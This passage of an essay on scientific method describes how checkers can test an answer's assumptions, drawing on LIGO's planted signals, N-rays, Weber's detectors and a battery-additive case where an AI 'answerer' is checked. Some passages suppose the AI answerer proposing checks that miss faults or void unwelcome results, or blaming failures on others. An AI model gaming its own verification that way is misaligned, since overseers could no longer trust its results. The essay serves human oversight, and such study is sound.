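| 500 | 650 | 510 | The set-up can show a 30% gain, and additive X didn't produce one |
| 500 | 505 | 510 | Something is hiding gains, so the result says little about additive X |
| 390 | 507 | 510 | The batch was poor, but both additives work |

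The agreement would void the test in the third case, because 390 is outside the agreed range for untreated cells. But the company would know a rerun was worth paying for.

A positive control can make a failure much stronger evidence against an additive. With 70% confidence that additive X works and 60% confidence in the test, a failure alone lowers confidence in X to 48%. Suppose vinylene carbonate is the control, and four in five of the faults that could hide X's effect would also hide the control's. If the control succeeds, confidence in the test rises to 88%, and the same failure then lowers confidence in X to about 22%.

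### Blinding

If the finished cells are numbered, the checkers can decide which ones are sound without knowing which contain additive X. But checkers who want the additive to fail may already have sealed its cells less carefully. To blind the assembly too, a colleague outside the test fills numbered bottles and keeps the key until the checkers have built, judged and cycled every cell. The answerer then can't blame a failure on the checkers' prejudice.

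In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Many French researchers confirmed his finding, detecting the rays by judging the brightness of a dimly lit thread by eye. According to Uygun-Tunc's *What is an informative replication?*, the mistake became clear only when the physicist Robert Wood secretly removed a prism that the effect was supposed to depend on, and the observers went on reporting N-rays. Wood had in effect run a negative control, which probably wouldn't have worked if the observers had known about it.

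The checkers can blind the answerer too. They could send it the first month of logs under code numbers and ask which cells look defective, before anyone knows how long the cells will last. It would have to answer without knowing which defects would help its case. If additive X changes a cell's voltage in a recognisable way, though, the answerer could work out which cells contain it. The checkers can test for this by asking another AI system to sort the same logs into two groups.

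### LIGO's planted signals

People may look harder for an effect when they know it is there, so a positive control is more convincing if the analysts don't know which run it is. For this reason, LIGO and Virgo, a similar observatory in Italy, planted false signals, called blind injections, in their own data. The analysts agreed beforehand that a few colleagues could secretly add one signal, several or none, and keep the details in a sealed envelope until the search was over.

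On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared. According to LIGO, the scientists on duty recognised the rising "chirp" of two black holes or neutron stars (the dense remains of dead stars) spiralling together. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they named it the Big Dog. They alerted telescope teams, whose preliminary results showed no afterglow. They calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, and they couldn't think of an instrumental fault that would affect detectors thousands of kilometres apart.

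Everyone knew that the signal might be a plant, but they carried on as if it were real. They wrote a paper announcing the first direct detection of gravitational waves. A separate committee checked the work, and the scientists voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. On 14 March 2011, in front of 300 people in Arcadia, California, and another 100 watching by video, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was a plant.

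The exercise tested everything from the detectors to the judgement of several hundred people. If they had missed the planted signal, a report of finding no waves would have meant little. Weinstein adds that because the signal might have been planted, every scientist had a reason to doubt it, whatever they already believed.

People checking a battery test could plant faults as well as effects. For example, a colleague could prepare twelve coded cells and secretly fill two of them with electrolyte containing 300 parts per million of water. The checkers would then give the AI the logs and ask which two cells are damp. Random guessing would identify both about once in 66 attempts. If the AI blames moisture for the 510 cycles but can't identify the damp cells, its diagnosis deserves little weight until a chemist has measured the water content.

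### Changing one assumption at a time

Controls can show that something is wrong with a set-up without showing what. *A Falsificationist Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses in Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2023) proposes a planned series of repeat experiments, called the Systematic Replications Framework, to identify the problem.

They designed it for fields such as psychology, where a typical hypothesis says that one thing predicts or causes another and researchers have to decide how to measure both. To test whether intelligence predicts social class, for example, a researcher might use scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, to measure intelligence, and use occupation to measure class. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis may be false. But SAT scores may also be a poor measure of intelligence, or occupation a poor measure of class. The framework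 separates these possibilities in four steps:

1. Repeat the original experiment as closely as possible. If the result changes, it may have depended on something peculiar to the first laboratory or sample.
2. Keep the measure of the first thing and change the measure of the second. The researcher might keep the SAT scores but measure class by income.
3. Go back to the original measure of the second thing and change the measure of the first, for instance by using a different intelligence test.
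4. Compare the results. If the prediction fails only when the researcher uses occupation, occupation is the likely culprit. If it succeeds only with SAT scores, the hypothesis depends on that one measure and is weaker than it seemed.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç want each change to test a plausible alternative explanation rather than be chosen at random. In one well-known experiment, psychologists reported that people walked more slowly after seeing words associated with old age. The original team timed them with hand-held stopwatches, and a later team used sensors, which removed an obvious source of error.

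They also recommend registering the whole series in advance, so that nobody can run many combinations and report only the ones that worked. Before they start, opponents only have to agree on what it would mean if the effect appeared with one measure and not with another, even if they disagree about which measure is best.

### Two laboratories and two suppliers

For the battery, the checkers might suspect the company's laboratory and the supplier of additive X. They could repeat the test with the same laboratory and supplier, with only the supplier changed, with only the laboratory changed, and with both changed. Each run takes most of a year, so they should start all four at once. In each run they compare treated cells with untreated ones, and the answerer predicts a ratio of at least 1.3.

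If we count each ratio as either about 1.0 or about 1.3, there are 16 possible patterns. These five are the most useful:

| Company lab, first supplier | Company lab, second supplier | Outside lab, first supplier | Outside lab, second supplier | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Neither the laboratory nor the supplier explains the failure |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | The first supplier's additive is faulty |
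| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | The company's laboratory made a mistake |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Two smaller problems combined, such as a sensitive batch of additive and a damp laboratory |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | One laboratory may have swapped the bottles |

The second pattern could also mean that the second supplier's additive contains an impurity that lengthens cell life by itself. The checkers can ask a chemist to analyse both batches. With this design, the checkers still end up testing each suspected fault separately, as Mayo recommends, but they know where to look first.

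Chance can also produce a misleading pattern. Suppose individual cell lifetimes have a standard deviation of 75 cycles, and the checkers treat any ratio below 1.15 as a failure. With five treated and five untreated cells in each combination, an additive that really adds 30% would fail in at least one of the four combinations about a quarter of the time. With ten of each, or 80 cells in total, this would happen about 7% of the time.

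If all four combinations fail, that is much stronger evidence against the answer than one failure. Suppose each laboratory and each supplier has a 10% chance of a fault that hides the effect, and there is a 5% chance of a fault that all four combinations share, such as unsuitable electrodes. One failed combination lowers the probability of H from 0.70 to 0.35, and four lower it to 0.14. Adding more laboratories and suppliers could not bring it much below 0.10, because the shared fault would remain possible. Uygun-Tunc takes a similar view of the N-ray episode, in which more confirmations by the same method would not have exposed the mistake because every observer relied on the same faulty way of judging brightness.

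### Why some fields can check more than others

The battery design works because checkers can replace the supplier while keeping everything else the same. Spescha (2026), in *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences*, argues that being able to check auxiliaries separately matters more than how many there are. A particle physics experiment relies on vastly more auxiliaries than Galileo's inclined-plane experiments did, but physicists can take much of their apparatus apart and test the pieces. Social scientists who analyse an existing dataset rely on fewer auxiliaries but usually can't separate them.

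Software is probably the easiest case. Checkers can pin the environment, which means fixing the exact version of every component a program uses, and rebuild it on another machine. Suppose a program works on one machine and fails on another, and 40 components differ. If one component causes the failure, checkers can find it in at most six runs by repeatedly swapping half of the remaining candidates, since 2⁶ = 64, which is more than 40. Each run may take only minutes, so they can settle within a day whether the wrong version was responsible. They may still have to argue about differences in hardware or whether the test program is correct.

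Machine-learning experiments also run on computers, but there the answerer can always say that nobody tuned the method enough. Training depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and the best value of one setting often depends on the others. Ten settings with five possible values each make almost ten million combinations. The checkers can't try them all, but they can make the answerer say beforehand how many trials its method needs, and give the standard method the same number. As a positive control, they can give the same number of trials to an older method that is known to work. If the older method shows its gain in those trials and the new one doesn't, the answerer has to claim that its method is unusually hard to tune, which is itself a drawback.

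In wet laboratories, where people work with liquids and living material, people checking a result can replace most ingredients but can never repeat a run exactly. Spescha describes how biologists use control experiments, often in place of complicated statistics, to rule out causes such as contamination. This keeps systematic error low, but a sample may be only a few mice, and the resulting noise is one reason many findings in biology have not replicated. Important findings get further tests because other laboratories need to reproduce them before building on them.

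People checking assumptions have the least control in field and clinical studies. In a clinical trial, doctors can assign patients at random, hide who gets the drug, and use blood tests to see whether patients took it. But if the drug fails, only another trial can show whether a higher dose or less severely ill patients would have made a difference. Researchers who analyse existing records can't intervene at all. Spescha points out that new laboratory runs produce new data that help expose faults, whereas repeated analyses of one dataset only give researchers more chances to find the result they want. Researchers can check whether a result holds when they vary doubtful choices in the analysis, but they may have searched for one that passes this check.

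Spescha explains the difference mainly by the advantages of working with physical objects. That doesn't seem quite right, because software isn't physical and a program is easier to take apart than a mouse. The advantage comes from being able to replace one part and quickly run the test again. Particle physicists have lost some of this advantage as their machines have grown too large to rebuild, and they now often simulate the changes instead.

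### Every check has its own assumptions

When the LIGO scientists opened their envelope, some of the details didn't match their analysis. They had thought the signal came from two black holes, but the signal their colleagues had planted was from a neutron star and a black hole in a different part of the sky. For a few hours the analysis seemed to be wrong. Then the team that had planted the signal found two errors in its own software, which had used an outdated model of the waves and reversed a sign for one detector. Once the scientists allowed for these errors, their analysis gave the right answers.

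Planting signals also added a new way to explain away a detection, since the signal might be a plant. When LIGO recorded its first real gravitational wave in September 2015, the scientists had to rule out another plant. Nobody had appointed a team to plant signals, and the channel that recorded planted signals was empty. Weinstein reports that they also considered whether a disaffected former employee had planted it, but couldn't work out how anyone would have hidden the evidence.

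So checking can never remove every assumption. Popper accepted this and thought scientists should stop testing their tests when further doubt becomes unreasonable. This seems right, and checkers can often reach that point quickly by using methods that work differently. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that biologists see the same pattern of dots in cells through microscopes that rely on different physics. He argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence if the microscopes all produced the same false image. If two methods of measuring water each miss 5% of damp bottles, and their errors are independent, both will miss only about one damp bottle in 400.

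### The experimenter's regress

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, argued that sometimes even good checks can't settle whether an experiment worked. Scientists trust a result if it comes from a good apparatus, but they judge the apparatus by whether it gives correct results. When nobody knows what the correct result is, the reasoning is circular, a problem Collins called the experimenter's regress.

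Collins's main example was Joseph Weber, who built some of the first gravitational-wave detectors out of large aluminium bars. In 1969 Weber announced that two detectors about 1,000 kilometres apart had repeatedly registered signals at the same time. About ten groups tried to repeat this and none succeeded, according to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010). Collins thought these failures could not settle whether Weber had detected gravitational waves, because the critics' detectors were not true copies of his. The critics had calibrated their detectors with artificial pulses, but nobody knew whether these resembled real gravitational waves. In Collins's view, scientists ended the dispute by negotiation, influenced by their careers and interests as well as by the evidence.

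Franklin argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the critics had much better evidence. They exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results. Their detectors registered the artificial pulses that Weber's method of analysis missed. Weber replied that real waves might last longer than expected and that his method was better at finding long pulses. The critics searched for long pulses and tried his method on their own data, but found nothing. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences. He had also reported coincidences between two data sets that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. Nautilus dates the consensus against his claim to 1975.

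Franklin's argument seems stronger, because the critics took Weber's excuses seriously enough to test them. But Franklin concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case was unusual, since in most experiments it is clear whether an artificial signal is a good substitute for the real one. Collins also concedes that when a scientist he studied got a type of laser to work after a struggle, nobody doubted it, because the laser could vaporise concrete.

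The battery test is more like the laser, because anyone can see whether cells with vinylene carbonate reach 650 cycles, whatever they think of additive X. Calibration and measurement are harder to separate at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest particle accelerator. In *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Perovic (2017) agrees that the two are closely connected there but argues that this doesn't lead to the experimenter's regress.

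### Factors nobody listed

In 2003 LIGO searched for short bursts of gravitational waves under rules the scientists had fixed before looking at the results. One event passed, but it turned out to be the noise of a propeller plane flying low over the observatory at Hanford, Washington, which happened to coincide with a small rise in noise at the other observatory in Louisiana. The scientists had no rule for excluding planes because private planes were not allowed over Hanford, but this pilot had got lost.

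The scientists could identify the plane because microphones all over the site had recorded it. Battery checkers should likewise record whatever is easy to record, such as humidity and the vapours in the room, even if the agreement sets no limit for it. A factor missing from the agreement still couldn't void the test, but the answerer could find support for its new claim in the records within a day instead of asking for another long run.

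LIGO's scientists argued bitterly over whether to leave the plane out of their calculations. Some wanted to follow the rules, while others thought it was too early in the project to apply them so strictly. Weinstein describes a similar problem with the 2015 signal, which had left traces in the data used to estimate the noise. He saw no right answer and suggested calculating the result with and without the traces. Battery checkers could also report both figures, as long as the agreement says which one decides the verdict.

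Repeating a test elsewhere can also help find unlisted factors, because many small details change unplanned. *Replication Studies* gives the example of an experimenter who is much friendlier to participants than the original one was, a detail that researchers rarely report. If additive X fails in two laboratories, vapour in one of them is unlikely to be the reason. Uygun-Tunc accepts that nobody can rule out every such factor, and Many Labs 5 could not do so by correcting the procedures that experts had criticised.

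The checkers can estimate roughly how many possible faults are missing from their list. They ask the answerer and an independent chemist to list possible faults separately. Suppose the answerer names 12, the chemist names 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The answerer has found 8 of the chemist's 10. If it found the same share of all the possible faults, there are about 15 in total, and the two lists together contain 14. If only 3 appeared on both, the estimate would be 40, and the checkers should keep looking. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate tends to be too low here, because both sides will think of the obvious faults and may overlook the same obscure ones.

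### When the control works and the new effect doesn't appear

Vinylene carbonate might tolerate traces of water that destroy additive X. The positive control would then succeed and additive X would fail, even though the answer was right. Weber made the same kind of objection when he claimed that real waves differed from the calibration pulses.

How much a successful control matters depends on how many faults the two additives share. If the control can detect four in five of the relevant faults, its success lowers confidence in additive X to about 22% after a failed test. If it can detect only one in five, confidence is 45%, hardly lower than with no control. Before the run, the checkers should therefore ask the answerer to agree that the control is fair or to suggest a known additive with similar weaknesses.

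Sometimes the known effect and the new one are so similar that the objection is weak. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo was looking for particles with one third or two thirds of an electron's charge. At first his apparatus measured charges of any size, which contradicted decades of experiments showing that charge comes in whole units. After he moved two metal plates further apart, it measured only whole units, and he reported finding no fractional charges. An apparatus that can distinguish one unit from two can probably also detect a third of a unit.

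For the battery, the checkers could test the doubtful step directly by opening two spare cells after 50 cycles and measuring how much additive X is left. If the amount matches what the answerer predicted beforehand, water did not destroy the additive early in the run.

### Checks that the answerer suggests

The checkers should ask the answerer to suggest checks of its own. But it could suggest a check that misses the fault it is meant to detect, or one so strict that it voids every test with an unwelcome result.

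The checkers can test whether a suggested check works without understanding the chemistry. Suppose the answerer says a certain colour reaction will show whether additive X is pure. A chemist prepares ten coded samples, tossing a coin to decide whether to contaminate each one. If the reaction cannot detect the contamination, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of classifying all ten correctly. To see whether the check is too strict, the checkers can try it on several bottles that an outside laboratory has already found to be pure.

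This can't reveal a check that the answerer left out, or show that the answerer chose the right limit for water. To check the limit, the checkers still have to store the additive in damp electrolyte first, and they should have an outside laboratory measure how much of it is left.
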